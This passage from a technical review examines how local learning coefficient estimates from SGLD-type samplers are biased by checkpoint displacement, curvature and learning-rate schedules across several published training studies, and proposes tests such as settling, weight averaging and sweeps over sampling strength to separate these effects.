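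Hitchcock and Hoogland tested whether other samplers are easier to calibrate than plain SGLD. Like Lau and colleagues, they used deep linear networks, but they knew the coefficient of the minimum they sampled, not just the smallest coefficient among all global minima. They constructed two kinds of minima. The *special* ones are the most degenerate, and Aoyagi's formula gives their coefficient. The *generic* ones are typically less degenerate, and finding their coefficient requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which is practical only up to about 10,000 parameters.

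The experiments tested five samplers over a range of step sizes on 100 networks per size, with up to about 100 million parameters at the special minima. Each chain ran for 50,000 steps, of which the last tenth was kept, and γ was 1. The samplers were plain SGLD, two that use momentum, and two that adapt the step for each weight. One of the adaptive samplers, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, rescales each weight's step as Adam does and scales the noise to match.

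At the special minima, the two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the others, and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD was also accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its chains diverged there. The adaptive samplers also ranked pairs of networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes, which matters because most studies interpret changes in λ̂ rather than its absolute value. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

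Preconditioning helps because it evens out the settling times of steep and shallow directions, as Adam does during training. The sampler also adjusts to each new checkpoint, so changes in curvature during training affect it less than they affect plain SGLD. But the noise scaling leaves the target distribution nearly unchanged, so each direction still contributes a/(2(a + γ)) in the long run. Preconditioning therefore reduces the estimate's dependence on chain length but not on γ. With γ = 1 and nβ at about 72,000, the benchmark has almost no bias from γ, so it does not test the strong localization common in language-model work.

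Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to the Adam-like sampler because RMSProp's failures are easier to see. Above a certain step size, its loss traces spike and its estimates become orders of magnitude too large, exceeding d/2, the maximum λ for a model with d parameters. The Adam-like sampler gets worse gradually, with no clear warning.

They found the same advantage when they estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer language model during training. RMSProp gave consistent curves with fewer spikes in the loss, and it returned invalid numbers when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and could return plausible but wrong values. The true coefficients for that model are unknown, so this comparison shows that RMSProp is more stable but not that its estimates are correct.

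Both adaptive samplers overestimated λ at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic minima but underestimated λ at special ones, and larger steps only made more of its chains fail.

Slow settling in degenerate directions is a plausible cause of the low values. At nβ = 72,000, a direction with loss w⁴ needs about 90 times as many steps to settle as a quadratic direction of curvature 1. If slow settling is the cause, plain SGLD's error depends on degeneracy and would exaggerate how far λ falls when a network moves to a more degenerate solution. The two momentum samplers did best over both kinds of minima, but only in networks small enough for the generic test.

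Deep linear networks are also a narrow class. Their learning coefficients always equal half the number of independent directions leading away from the nearby minima. In general this value is only an upper bound, so the benchmark does not contain the strongest forms of degeneracy. Every network in it starts exactly at a minimum, so a sampler that does well there may still give a displaced estimate at a checkpoint from the middle of training. At such a checkpoint, a sampler that settles faster will remove more of the excess loss and displace the estimate more.

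## What published training curves can and cannot show

Displacement and curvature can both change λ̂ while the true λ stays the same. How much of a published curve they could explain depends on the learning rate, whether it changed during the run, how close the training loss came to zero, and the sampler's settings. For the image classifiers that Lau and colleagues trained, the training loss limits how much displacement can matter.

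### Image classifiers at constant learning rates

The classifiers were ResNet18 networks, a standard image-recognition architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sweep varied one training setting, with five random seeds per value, and estimated λ̂ at evenly spaced checkpoints. In the learning-rate sweep, SGD without momentum ran for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 at a constant rate of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues conclude that these settings push training towards simpler solutions.

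The learning rate is constant within each run, so learning-rate decay cannot cause a jump in these curves. But the learning rate differs between runs, so their checkpoints may also differ in how far they are above the floor.

The loss here can't be negative, so a checkpoint's excess loss is at most its training loss. Displacement can therefore lower λ̂ by at most nβ times the training loss. An untrained ten-class classifier that guesses has a loss of about 2.3, so at nβ = 4,621 the limit is about 10,600. Once the loss is 0.001, the limit is about 5. Displacement could therefore dominate the early part of each curve and hardly affect the late part. Lau and colleagues report that the training loss reached zero in most runs, so displacement probably doesn't explain most of the differences at the end of training.

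Curvature is a bigger problem late in training, because these short chains undercount shallow directions. A chain settles in a direction only if the curvature h there is about 0.36 or more. Much shallower directions each add about 1.3h to λ̂ instead of 1/2. For example, 10,000 quadratic directions of curvature 0.01 add 5,000 to λ but only about 130 to λ̂. If their curvature falls tenfold, they still add 5,000 to λ but only about 13 to λ̂.

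As a classifier fits its training data and its loss approaches zero, the loss surface becomes flatter. In a two-class problem, the margin is the correct class's logit minus the other's. If the model gives the correct class probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is almost equal to the loss when the loss is small.

| Training loss | Largest possible shift from displacement | Curvature with respect to the margin |
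|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4,621 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | −462 | 0.086 |
| 0.01 | −46 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | −4.6 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | −0.5 | 0.0001 |

Losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 both look like zero on a plot with a linear axis, but the loss landscape is about a hundred times flatter at the second, if the margins are equally sensitive to the weights in both cases. The loss also has no minimum at finite weights, because a network that classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its outputs. So λ is not strictly defined for these runs, and λ̂ can keep falling as long as training continues.

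Training reaches small losses sooner at higher learning rates. In the simplest model, the loss is exp(−m) for a single margin m, and gradient descent reduces it to about 1/(ηt) after t steps. After 30,000 steps, that is about 0.007 at η = 0.005 and 0.0002 at η = 0.2. The curvature differs by the same factor of 40, and the contribution of shallow directions to λ̂ would too. Real networks don't follow this formula exactly, but even with no difference in degeneracy, it predicts the order that Lau and colleagues found.

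The steepest directions add a smaller distortion of the same sign. The stability limit on curvature, 2/η, is 10 at the highest learning rate and 400 at the lowest. The sampler's step size inflates a direction's contribution by about 10% at a curvature of 400 and by a negligible amount at 10.

The other sweeps differ in what they can add, partly because the samplers were not equally able to reach shallow directions.

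| Sweep | Values | Training steps | Curvature a direction needs to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | 30,000 | 0.36 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | 100,000 | 0.43 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | 20,000 | 0.36 |
| L2 penalty, with momentum 0.9 | 0 to 0.1 | 15,000 | 2.2 |
| L2 penalty, no momentum | 0 to 0.1 | 50,000 | 2.2 |

The batch-size sweep is the most informative. Every run used η = 0.01 for the same number of steps, so the simple margin model predicts the same final loss for all of them. The gradient noise varied with batch size, and the lower λ̂ for small batches is good evidence that noise itself changes where training ends up. The noise could still have moved the weights to a flatter region rather than a more degenerate one. The smallest batches also covered the data only 32 times, compared with about 2,000 times for the largest, so some small-batch runs may have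 ended with enough training loss for displacement to affect λ̂.

The momentum sweep repeats much of the learning-rate sweep, because at η = 0.05 it covers effective learning rates from 0.05 to 0.5. A run with μ = 0.5 should behave much like a run without momentum at η = 0.1. Lau and colleagues also repeated the learning-rate and batch-size sweeps with momentum 0.9 and found a very similar pattern. These repeats show that the pattern is reproducible, but they can't distinguish a curvature effect from a change in λ, since either would reproduce.

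The L2 sweeps are the hardest to interpret, partly because the training loss differed from the sampler's loss and the penalties were very strong. In the runs with momentum, which lasted 15,000 steps, the largest penalty (0.1) shrinks any weight that the loss does not hold in place by a factor of e every 1,000 steps. The unpenalized loss probably stays well above zero under such a penalty, so the limit on displacement is loose. The sampler also took shorter steps in these sweeps and had time to settle only in directions with curvature above about 2.2. In layers that come before normalization, shrinking the weights raises the curvature, which should raise λ̂. The estimates fell, so this curvature effect doesn't explain the result.

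The error bars are 95% confidence intervals over the five seeds. They do not cover any of these effects, because a bias that depends on the learning rate is the same for every seed. Removing negative estimates by hand raises the averages most where displacement is largest. If displacement was larger at high learning rates, the removal would have shrunk the reported differences between learning rates.

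### The regression transformer and its changing learning rate

Hoogland and colleagues studied a small regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs generated by a new, randomly drawn linear rule, and the model has to infer the rule from the earlier examples to predict the next output. Learning from the prompt in this way is called in-context learning. They trained the model using Adam, with a learning rate that rose linearly to 0.003 at the middle of the run and then fell.

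The outputs include random noise, so the model can never predict them exactly and its gradients stay noisy throughout training. Unlike the image classifiers, it therefore keeps a noise floor, which under Adam is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The table shows how the schedule alone would change λ̂ if the learning rate fell linearly back to zero and the noise floor lowered λ̂ by, for example, 50 at the peak learning rate.

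| Point in the run | Learning rate | Shift in λ̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0003 | −5 |
| 25% | 0.0015 | −25 |
| 50% | 0.0030 | −50 |
| 75% | 0.0015 | −25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Hoogland and colleagues find the plateaus that mark stage boundaries by lightly smoothing the λ̂ curve and measuring its slope against the logarithm of the training step. On that scale, 5% to 50% of the run covers a factor of ten in time, while the second half covers only a factor of two. The schedule alone would therefore produce a long, gentle fall and then a steep recovery, and the method would probably mark a boundary at the midpoint, where the curve turns.

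Suppose, for example, that the true λ rises as the model learns and then levels off. Early on, λ rises faster than the noise floor lowers the estimate, so λ̂ rises. Once λ levels off, λ̂ falls until the middle of the run and then rises again. The curve therefore has three stages, although λ rose only once.

A smooth shift in λ̂ also moves boundaries that reflect real changes in the solution. Suppose that λ peaks at step 100,000 and then drops by 10 as the step count roughly triples. If the noise floor is lowering λ̂ by 20 per tenfold increase in steps around that point, λ̂ will peak at about step 56,000.

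A stage's position in the schedule therefore matters as much as its shape. Before the midpoint, a rising noise floor lowers λ̂, so a fall in λ̂ could come from the noise floor or from a real change in the local learning coefficient. After the midpoint, the noise floor falls and raises λ̂, so a rise is ambiguous in the same way. A rise before the midpoint or a fall after it is harder to attribute to the noise floor, which pushes λ̂ in the opposite direction.

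The rise in λ̂ after about step 20,000, described earlier, meets this test because the learning rate was still climbing, and the higher noise floor and falling Hessian trace should both have reduced λ̂. The remaining alternative to a real increase in λ is that the model's excess loss was still falling as it descended its valley, which also raises λ̂.

Displacement should also show up in the loss. If the sampling strength nβ is set to m/log m, where m is the sampler batch size, then nβ is about 22 for m = 100 and about 148 for m = 1,024. The estimates varied by about 4 between sampler seeds, so a fall would have to be perhaps 10 or more to be convincing. For displacement alone to cause a fall of 10, the excess loss would have to grow by about 0.46 at nβ = 22 or 0.07 at nβ = 148. If the training loss doesn't rise during the fall, the loss at the valley floor would have to drop by at least that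 much.

Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages when they retrained the models from different seeds, but if those runs shared a schedule, its effects would repeat too. They also found that Hessian statistics did not show the clear boundaries that λ̂ did. The noise floor could still explain those boundaries, because it depends on the learning rate and the gradient noise as well as on curvature.

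### Layer-norm collapse as a cause of falling λ̂

A collapse in the regression transformer's layer-normalization weights could be a structural reason for falls in λ̂. After rescaling the signals, layer normalization multiplies each channel by a learned weight, its gain. If a gain goes to zero, nothing passes through that channel, and the weights applied to it no longer affect the output.

This can lower the true λ by a lot. Suppose 64 weights read from a channel the model doesn't need. If all 64 weights are zero and the gain is not, each weight is a quadratic direction, and together they add 32 to λ. If the gain is zero instead, the weights can take any values and only the gain affects the loss, so the total contribution is 1/2. Both solutions compute the same function, but the second is much more degenerate. A collapse like this would therefore be a real change in the solution, and it could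 happen without any visible change in the model's behaviour.

If a gain shrinks without reaching zero and the model still uses the channel, the 64 weights can grow to compensate, and they still add 32 to λ. But the curvature along them is proportional to the square of the gain, so λ̂ falls. The table uses the sampler settings of the two-layer language model (nβ = 22, γ = 100) and a curvature of 10 when the gain is 1.

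| Gain | Curvature along the 64 weights | Contribution to λ̂ | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 32 |

So most of the fall in λ̂ would come before λ had changed at all. The collapse explains the estimate whether or not the gains reach zero, but we can conclude that the solution has become more degenerate only if they do.

The schedule may also have helped cause the collapse. Large, noisy steps can push weights towards solutions that are less sensitive to noise, such as one where a channel has zero gain. If that happened, the fall in λ̂ would reflect both a real change in the solution and the rising learning rate, and a run with a constant rate might not have shown the fall. The collapse can be seen directly in the weights, so evidence for it does not depend on the sampler settings.

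### The language model at a constant rate

The two-layer language model is a useful contrast because its learning rate was constant. Hoogland and colleagues trained this attention-only model on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. Its λ̂ curve had five stages. In the first, the model learned which word fragments tend to follow which. In the second, it began to use the position of words and learned common longer sequences. In the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which consists of two types of attention head that together continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Heads of the first type attend to the previous fragment, and heads of the second type use that information to find what followed the last time.

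None of these boundaries can come from a change in the learning rate. The noise floor can still move, because it depends on the gradient noise and the curvature, but that would reflect a change in the network. The stages also match changes that Hoogland and colleagues measured without the sampler, such as the appearance of particular attention heads and a sudden improvement in the model's use of context. The boundaries therefore probably mark real events in training.

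It is less clear that λ̂ measures how degenerate the model is in each stage. At this model's sampler settings, the earlier approximation for a strong pull becomes

0.11 × (total curvature) − 4.8 × (squared gradient norm)

At a checkpoint where the gradient norm is 1, the second term lowers λ̂ by 4.8. If the gradient norm then falls to 0.5, λ̂ rises by 3.6 even if the curvature and λ stay the same. Both the curvature and the gradient could well change while a network forms an induction circuit. The curve could therefore be accurate about when something happened but misleading about how λ changed.

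This distinction matters for the regression transformer too, but there a change in the learning rate could create a boundary by itself, so the language model's boundaries are better evidence of when the network developed.

### Natural gradient against SGD

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* compares the two optimizers on small fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of digits and clothes), and estimates λ̂ after every pass through the data. Networks trained with natural gradient descent had higher λ̂ over a range of sizes, and also had a higher Hessian trace. The paper attributes this to natural gradient descent moving away from highly degenerate regions because it takes larger steps in flat directions.

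The noise floor doesn't explain this result. Under the approximation from the earlier quadratic example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, natural gradient descent has an excess loss of about 0.00002 in every direction. At the default nβ of about 5,450 for 60,000 examples, that lowers each direction's contribution to λ̂ by 0.11. SGD lowers it by 0.11h, where h is the direction's curvature, so the reduction is smaller wherever h is below 1. In those directions, the noise floor should make natural gradient descent's estimates lower than SGD's.

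Incomplete descent could produce the published difference. At a learning rate of 0.01, SGD needs about 10,000 steps to reduce the displacement by a factor of e in a direction of curvature 0.01. Natural gradient descent needs about 100 steps in every direction where the curvature exceeds its smoothing constant, a small number added to each curvature to keep the steps from becoming too large. SGD's checkpoints may therefore still have excess loss in shallow directions where natural gradient descent has reached the minimum, which would lower SGD's λ̂.

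The paper's smoothing experiment, in which less smoothing gave higher λ̂, fits this explanation as well as it fits the paper's own explanation. With less smoothing, natural gradient descent takes full-sized steps in more of the shallow directions, so it reaches the floor in more of them.

The higher Hessian trace means that curvature could also have raised λ̂, since λ̂ is higher in a sharper valley even when λ is the same. But λ̂ levelled off during training while the trace kept falling, so the trace alone doesn't determine λ̂.

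In a second set of experiments, the experimenters trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units using SGD until λ̂ had stabilized. They then made two copies, continuing one with SGD and switching the other to natural gradient descent. λ̂ often rose after the switch, while under SGD it stayed steady or rose more slowly. Higher learning rates for natural gradient descent made λ̂ rise faster and level off higher, whereas a higher noise floor would have done the opposite.

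To check whether the larger steps were responsible, the experimenters also raised SGD's learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.01. The training and validation losses fell sharply, but λ̂ did not rise. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing how λ̂ responds to a sudden change in learning rate, although the rate went up rather than down and the network was still far from converged.

The loss fell sharply after λ̂ stabilized, so the network still had a lot left to learn at that point. At a learning rate of 0.0001, SGD needs about 10,000 steps to reduce its distance from a minimum by a factor of e in a direction of curvature 1. With batches of 128, that is about 21 passes through the data. A level λ̂ curve is therefore not evidence that a checkpoint has reached a minimum.

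If the network had only moved further down the same valley, and the chains had reached the floor each time, λ̂ should have risen by nβ times the fall in excess loss. At the default nβ, a fall of 0.1 would raise λ̂ by about 545. Several things could explain why λ̂ did not rise. The sampler may have stayed so close to each checkpoint that it recovered little of the excess loss. The network may have moved into another valley with a lower floor, so its excess loss fell less than its loss did. Or the landscape may have become flatter as the classifier grew more confident, which would cancel the rise.

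The result is evidence against the idea that λ̂ simply rises as the training loss falls, but it is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the rise under natural gradient descent comes from the optimizer itself. Raising SGD's learning rate to 0.01 speeds up descent by the same factor in every direction, but the shallow directions are still slow. Natural gradient descent speeds up the shallow directions most, so the SGD control does not rule out faster descent in those directions as the reason λ̂ rose.

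### Grokking and the end of memorization

The displacement problem is smaller when the training loss is near zero, as in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time before suddenly improving. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking in two-layer networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. The main experiment used a prime of 53, 1,024 hidden units, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 100 random seeds.

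λ̂ rose to a peak after the network had memorized the training examples and then fell as its accuracy on new examples rose. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler one that generalizes. The sampling strength was 30, so a training loss of 0.01 would allow displacement to lower λ̂ by at most 0.3. Displacement is therefore an unlikely explanation for the peak.

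Curvature is a more serious alternative explanation. Assuming one step per draw, with γ = 5 and 600 draws after 100 burn-in steps of size 0.0001, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.7 to contribute half of its full amount to λ̂. The Hessian trace also rose and fell with λ̂ until the end of the grokking phase, so a landscape that became sharper and then flatter could have produced much of the λ̂ curve.

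After that, λ̂ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. If λ̂ had followed the total curvature, it would have risen too, so this is some of the best evidence in these studies that a fall in λ̂ reflects something other than total curvature. It isn't conclusive, because the trace depends mostly on steep directions, which already contribute nearly their full 1/2 to λ̂. Shallow directions could have become flatter while steep ones became sharper. Cullen and colleagues suggest something similar, that weight decay simplified the network while sharpening the directions that still mattered.

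The paper's theory gives limited support for the fall in λ̂. For a generic solution that uses all its hidden units, the formula is λ = K(3p − 1)/2, where K is the number of hidden units and p is the prime, which gives 80,896 for the main experiment. The formula for memorization with frozen hidden weights gives a lower value, between about 2,800 and 27,000. The two values are not directly comparable, because freezing the hidden weights removes most of the directions the network can vary in. But the formulas predict a fall only if the trained network uses far fewer distinct units than it has, which the paper allows for. The experiments confirm that the final λ̂ grows linearly with both p and K, but Cullen and colleagues interpret the absolute values only up to a scale that depends on the estimator.

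Cullen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates gave lower peaks in λ̂ and shorter delays before generalization. The peak values come from different runs with different learning rates, so the same caution applies as in the ResNet18 sweeps. A higher rate could make training avoid the most complex solutions, or it could keep training in flatter regions where the sampler gives lower estimates. They describe the link between this trend and the theory as an interpretation, not a derivation.

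### Reinforcement learning and the slow fall after learning stops

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* trained agents to find a goal in an 11-by-11 grid of open cells. In about 40% of training episodes, the goal was in the top-left corner. The agents first learned to move up or left at random, then to head for the corner and pass through the goal if it was on the way, and finally to go straight to the goal. Across 25 training runs, the average λ̂ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose rapidly at each transition.

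Here the loss is the agent's regret, which also can't be negative, so displacement can lower λ̂ by at most nβ times the regret. With nβ at 1,000, a regret of 0.1 would allow a shift of 100. Displacement could therefore lower the estimates more in the early phases, when regret is high, than in the last, which would exaggerate the steps in the staircase. The paper also warns of chains that spend much of their time at better policies than the checkpoint's, so that the sampler in effect trains the agent. The experiments used a strong localization of 200 partly to prevent this.

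The first-phase estimates are somewhat reassuring because they were positive and varied by only about 6 between runs. They would have been negative if chains had regularly escaped to much better policies. The increases at the transitions are also large, and the agents' behaviour visibly changes. A real increase in λ is a good explanation for these increases, although their sizes are less certain.

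In the second half of the last phase, λ̂ gradually fell in every run, while the policy and the regret barely changed. The paper's explanation is that training was settling on simpler ways to represent the same policy. Displacement doesn't explain the fall, because the regret was already low. At a regret of 0.01, displacement could account for at most 10 of an average estimate of 329. Any further decrease in regret would reduce the displacement, which would raise λ̂.

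Flattening could explain a fall in λ̂ here, by the same mechanism as in the image classifiers. As an agent becomes more certain of its moves, the chance of a wrong move shrinks, and the curvature of the regret shrinks with it. Suppose the remaining regret falls from 0.002 to 0.0005. The change would be hard to see on a training curve, but the curvature would fall by about a factor of four. With these settings, γ/(nβ) is 0.2, so a direction whose curvature fell from 0.2 to 0.05 would contribute 0.1 to λ̂ instead of 0.25. Simpler representations would also lower λ̂, and curves of λ̂ and regret alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

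## Ways to tell a changed solution from a displaced checkpoint

A curve of λ̂ may not show why the estimate changed, but researchers who still have the checkpoints can test three possible causes. The checkpoints may sit at different heights above the same valley floor (displacement). The valley may have become steeper, which raises the estimate without changing λ (sharpening). The solution may also have changed, so that the true λ is different.

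In an invented example, a run cuts its learning rate tenfold. The estimate λ̂ is 270 at checkpoint A, just before the cut, and 480 at checkpoint B, a few thousand steps later. The sampler uses nβ = 4,621 and a weak γ.

### Settling the checkpoint

The most direct test is to remove the excess loss by training further from the checkpoint, with much less noise, until the loss stops falling, and then to rerun the sampler with the same settings. This extra training should minimize the sampler's loss, without weight decay, because excess loss is defined by that loss.

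Lowering the learning rate in stages is better than dropping it almost to zero, which would barely move the weights. Another option is full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise and so allows large steps. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step halves the displacement in a direction of curvature 1, but the excess loss in a direction of curvature 0.01 takes about 100 steps to fall by a factor of e.

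Full-batch descent takes a lot of compute. On 50,000 images, 1,000 steps use about as many example gradients as eight of the ResNet18 estimates by Lau and colleagues, or three of their 30,000-step training runs. For a language model the full dataset is too large, so the settling run has to use large batches or a fixed subset. A small subset is risky because the network can overfit it, which lowers the loss on the subset without bringing the weights closer to a minimum of the full-dataset loss.

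The table shows what settling would do to A and B under each explanation. In the mixed case, λ is 400 at A and 500 at B, and both checkpoints are displaced.

| Explanation | Loss removed at A | λ̂ at A afterwards | Loss removed at B | λ̂ at B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement only | 0.050 | 500 | 0.004 | 500 |
| Changed solution only | 0 | 270 | 0 | 480 |
| Both | 0.028 | 400 | 0.004 | 500 |
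| Sharpening only | 0 | 270 | 0 | 480 |

If displacement is the only cause, settling closes the gap of 210. In the mixed case, a gap of 100 remains after settling. Settling does not distinguish a changed solution from sharpening, because neither depends on excess loss.

The KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after settling, averaged over many inputs, shows whether settling changed what the network computes. If the model's predicted probabilities roughly match the data, the divergence should be about equal to the loss removed, which is 0.050 at A. Two checkpoints from the steady stretch before the cut should differ by about twice that if they are far enough apart for their jitter to be independent. A much larger divergence means that the network moved to a different function.

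A divergence of the expected size does not prove that the function is the same, because learning a new pattern can also change the outputs by about as much as it lowers the loss. It helps to check which inputs the divergence comes from, since jitter should affect most inputs a little, while a newly learned pattern should mostly affect the inputs that contain it.

Settling can also mislead if A is near a saddle, because descent will carry it to a different solution, or with a classifier that already fits every example. Such a classifier never settles, and its loss landscape keeps flattening throughout the run.

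A long settling run can also sharpen the valley, because a lower learning rate allows higher curvature. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) suggests how much sharpening to expect by testing how far the learning rate could be multiplied at a checkpoint before training diverged. A factor near 1 means training is at the stability limit, as it was at most checkpoints before an abrupt learning-rate cut.

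After the learning rate was cut to 60% and 45% of a peak of 0.002, the median factors were 1.3 and 1.4, respectively. Unchanged curvature would have given about 1.7 and 2.2, so the curvature that limits the optimizer seems to have risen by roughly 30% and 60%. After a cut to 70%, training was back at the limit at 26 of 36 later checkpoints for a peak rate of 0.008, but at none for 0.0005. Some sharpening after a decay is therefore plausible, but it may not be large enough to reach the new limit.

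The test also works in reverse, by training from checkpoint B at the old, higher learning rate for a few hundred steps. If displacement caused the rise, λ̂ should drop back to about 270 as the noise in the weights increases. If the solution changed, some of the difference should remain, unless the higher rate pushes the network back to the old solution.

### Averaging nearby weights

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduces jitter without further training. The test is to average K checkpoints, taken while the learning rate was constant and the loss steady, and estimate λ̂ at the average. In a quadratic valley, if the checkpoints are independent draws from the jitter, the average has 1/K of their excess loss. With K = 10, the excess loss in the stretch around A would fall from 0.050 to 0.005, and λ̂ would rise from 270 to 477. If a changed solution or sharpening were the cause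 instead, averaging would have little effect on λ̂.

Another check is to plot the loss at the averages against 1/K. The points should fall on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at the floor loss. This gives an estimate of ΔL from only a few loss evaluations.

*WSM* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates checkpoint averaging to learning-rate decay. Each later checkpoint equals the first plus the updates made since, so an average of them all counts early updates more than late ones. With four equally weighted checkpoints, the updates in the three intervals between them count for 75%, 50% and 25%, which is a linear decay. The paper gives a formula for the weights that reproduce any steadily falling schedule.

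The formula assumes that the updates are independent and ignores the optimizer's state. For an abrupt tenfold cut in the learning rate, it puts a weight of 0.9 on the first checkpoint, 0.1 on the last and zero on those between. If the first and last checkpoints are independent, their average keeps 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the excess loss, whereas a real cut would eventually leave about 10%. In a real run, the gradients depend on the model's current parameters, and averaging old checkpoints cannot reproduce that. Weighting the checkpoints equally works better for removing jitter.

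Tian and colleagues tested averaging on a language model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one input. They started from a checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and trained two branches for another 400 billion tokens. One branch decayed the learning rate, and the other kept it constant and averaged its checkpoints. The best averaged model had a mean benchmark score of 63.95, compared with 62.67 for the best decayed model. This is good evidence that averaging can replace decay in a large model, but benchmark scores measure excess loss only indirectly.

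They also found that the length of training the average covers matters more than the number of checkpoints or the interval between them. This is expected in the quadratic valley, where at η = 0.1 the jitter in a direction of curvature 0.01 stays correlated for about 1,000 steps. Averaging ten checkpoints from within 500 steps would therefore remove hardly any of it.

However, the network may learn during a long window, in which case the average mixes different solutions and may not be a solution itself. Even without learning, averaging fails on a curved valley floor. In the model that multiplies its input by a and b, where the correct product is 6, the points (2, 3) and (1, 6) both have zero loss, but their average, (1.5, 4.5), has a product of 6.75.

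The test fails if the averaged weights have a higher loss than the checkpoints that went into them. In networks with normalization layers, averaging cancels some of the noise in the weights and so reduces their norm, which raises the curvature and can raise λ̂. With batch normalization, the stored activation statistics also need recomputing for the averaged weights.

### Repeating the estimate at several sampling strengths

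Papers that publish λ̂ curves could report nβ·ΔL beside each estimate. In the example, they would report "λ̂ = 270, nβ·ΔL = 230", where the correction is almost as large as the estimate. ΔL can come from settling or from the averages. Papers should measure both losses on the same examples, because at the example's nβ an error of 0.002 in ΔL shifts the correction by 9.

The estimate's dependence on nβ is a separate test. Displacement lowers λ̂ in proportion to nβ, while a quadratic valley's λ doesn't depend on it. To keep the comparison clean, raise γ in proportion to nβ. If γ = g·nβ, each direction has r = h/(h + g), which is the same at every sampling strength, and

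λ̂ = ½ Σ r − nβ · Σ (hδ²/2)·r(2 − r)

The estimate at a displaced checkpoint is a straight line in nβ. Its intercept is the estimate the same sampler would give at the floor, and its slope is minus the excess loss that the chain removes. The step size ε should shrink as nβ grows, keeping ε·nβ constant, so that the same number of steps equilibrates each direction equally well at every nβ. The sampler's batch size has to grow with nβ to keep the share of gradient noise constant.

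| nβ | A, displaced only | B, displaced only | A, changed only | B, changed only | A, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 496 | 270 | 480 | 372 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 491 | 270 | 480 | 344 |
| 4,621 | 270 | 480 | 270 | 480 | 270 |
| 9,242 | 40 | 460 | 270 | 480 | 140 |

In the first column, λ̂ falls by 180 between nβ = 1,000 and 4,621, a slope of −0.050. Settling should lower the loss by the same amount, 0.050. If the two amounts differ, one of the tests has gone wrong, for instance because the network learned something new while settling.

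If γ stays fixed instead, raising nβ weakens localization and raises the estimate at the floor, which can hide the drop caused by displacement. At γ = 100, for example, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.09 to the estimate when nβ is 22 and 0.34 when nβ is 220.

λ̂ can also rise with nβ for a reason that has nothing to do with the sampler's errors. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a learning coefficient at a finite loss scale, which is the volume-scaling exponent at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit of zero. Their example has the same form as the earlier loss 0.01w² + w⁴, whose estimate rises from about 1/4 towards 1/2 as nβ increases.

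Chen and Murfet expect something similar in language models, where a higher β should make the estimate sensitive to rarer word pairs. So λ̂ can rise with nβ at a true minimum, and a flat sweep may hide a small displacement that cancels the rise. A fall in λ̂ is more informative. Some landscapes are more degenerate at finer scales, which also makes λ̂ fall as nβ rises, but at a minimum λ̂ levels off above zero. A straight-line fall through zero indicates either displacement or a chain that has escaped to lower loss, since both produce the same line.

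Cullen and colleagues describe a sweep over sampling strengths for a different purpose, to get a less biased estimate of λ. They regress λ̂ on 1/log(nβ) and use the intercept as the estimate. This makes sense at a minimum, which their theory assumes. Applied to the "A, displaced only" column above, the regression gives an intercept of about −1,100, although λ is 500. It is therefore worth plotting λ̂ against nβ before fitting the regression.

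For calibration, Hoogland and colleagues suggest making β as large as possible, up to 1/log n, as long as the chains converge and stay stable. A larger β makes the estimate more local at a minimum of the loss, but it increases the error at a displaced checkpoint.

### Varying localization, step size and chain length

Varying how far the sampler can move helps separate a changed solution from sharpening, while settling, averaging and the nβ sweep do little to separate them. If sharpening caused the gap between the estimates at A and B, the gap should shrink as γ gets weaker or the chains get longer, because more directions then contribute their full 1/2 at both checkpoints. If the solution changed, the gap should remain once the chains have settled.

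Suppose λ is 500 at both checkpoints, with 1,000 equal quadratic directions, but the curvature quadruples between A and B and the chains are too short for A. If εaT is 0.78 at A and 3.12 at B, the estimates are 271 and 478, close to the 270 and 480 in the example. Making the chains four times longer gives 478 and 500, so the gap shrinks from 207 to 22. If A and B were instead two different solutions and the chains had already fully settled, making them four times longer would still give 270 and 480.

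A sweep over chain length requires running only the longest chain, because its running estimate of λ̂ also gives the result for every shorter one. Hoogland and colleagues recommend plotting this estimate against the number of steps. A curve that is still rising at A and flat at B suggests that chain length caused at least part of the gap.

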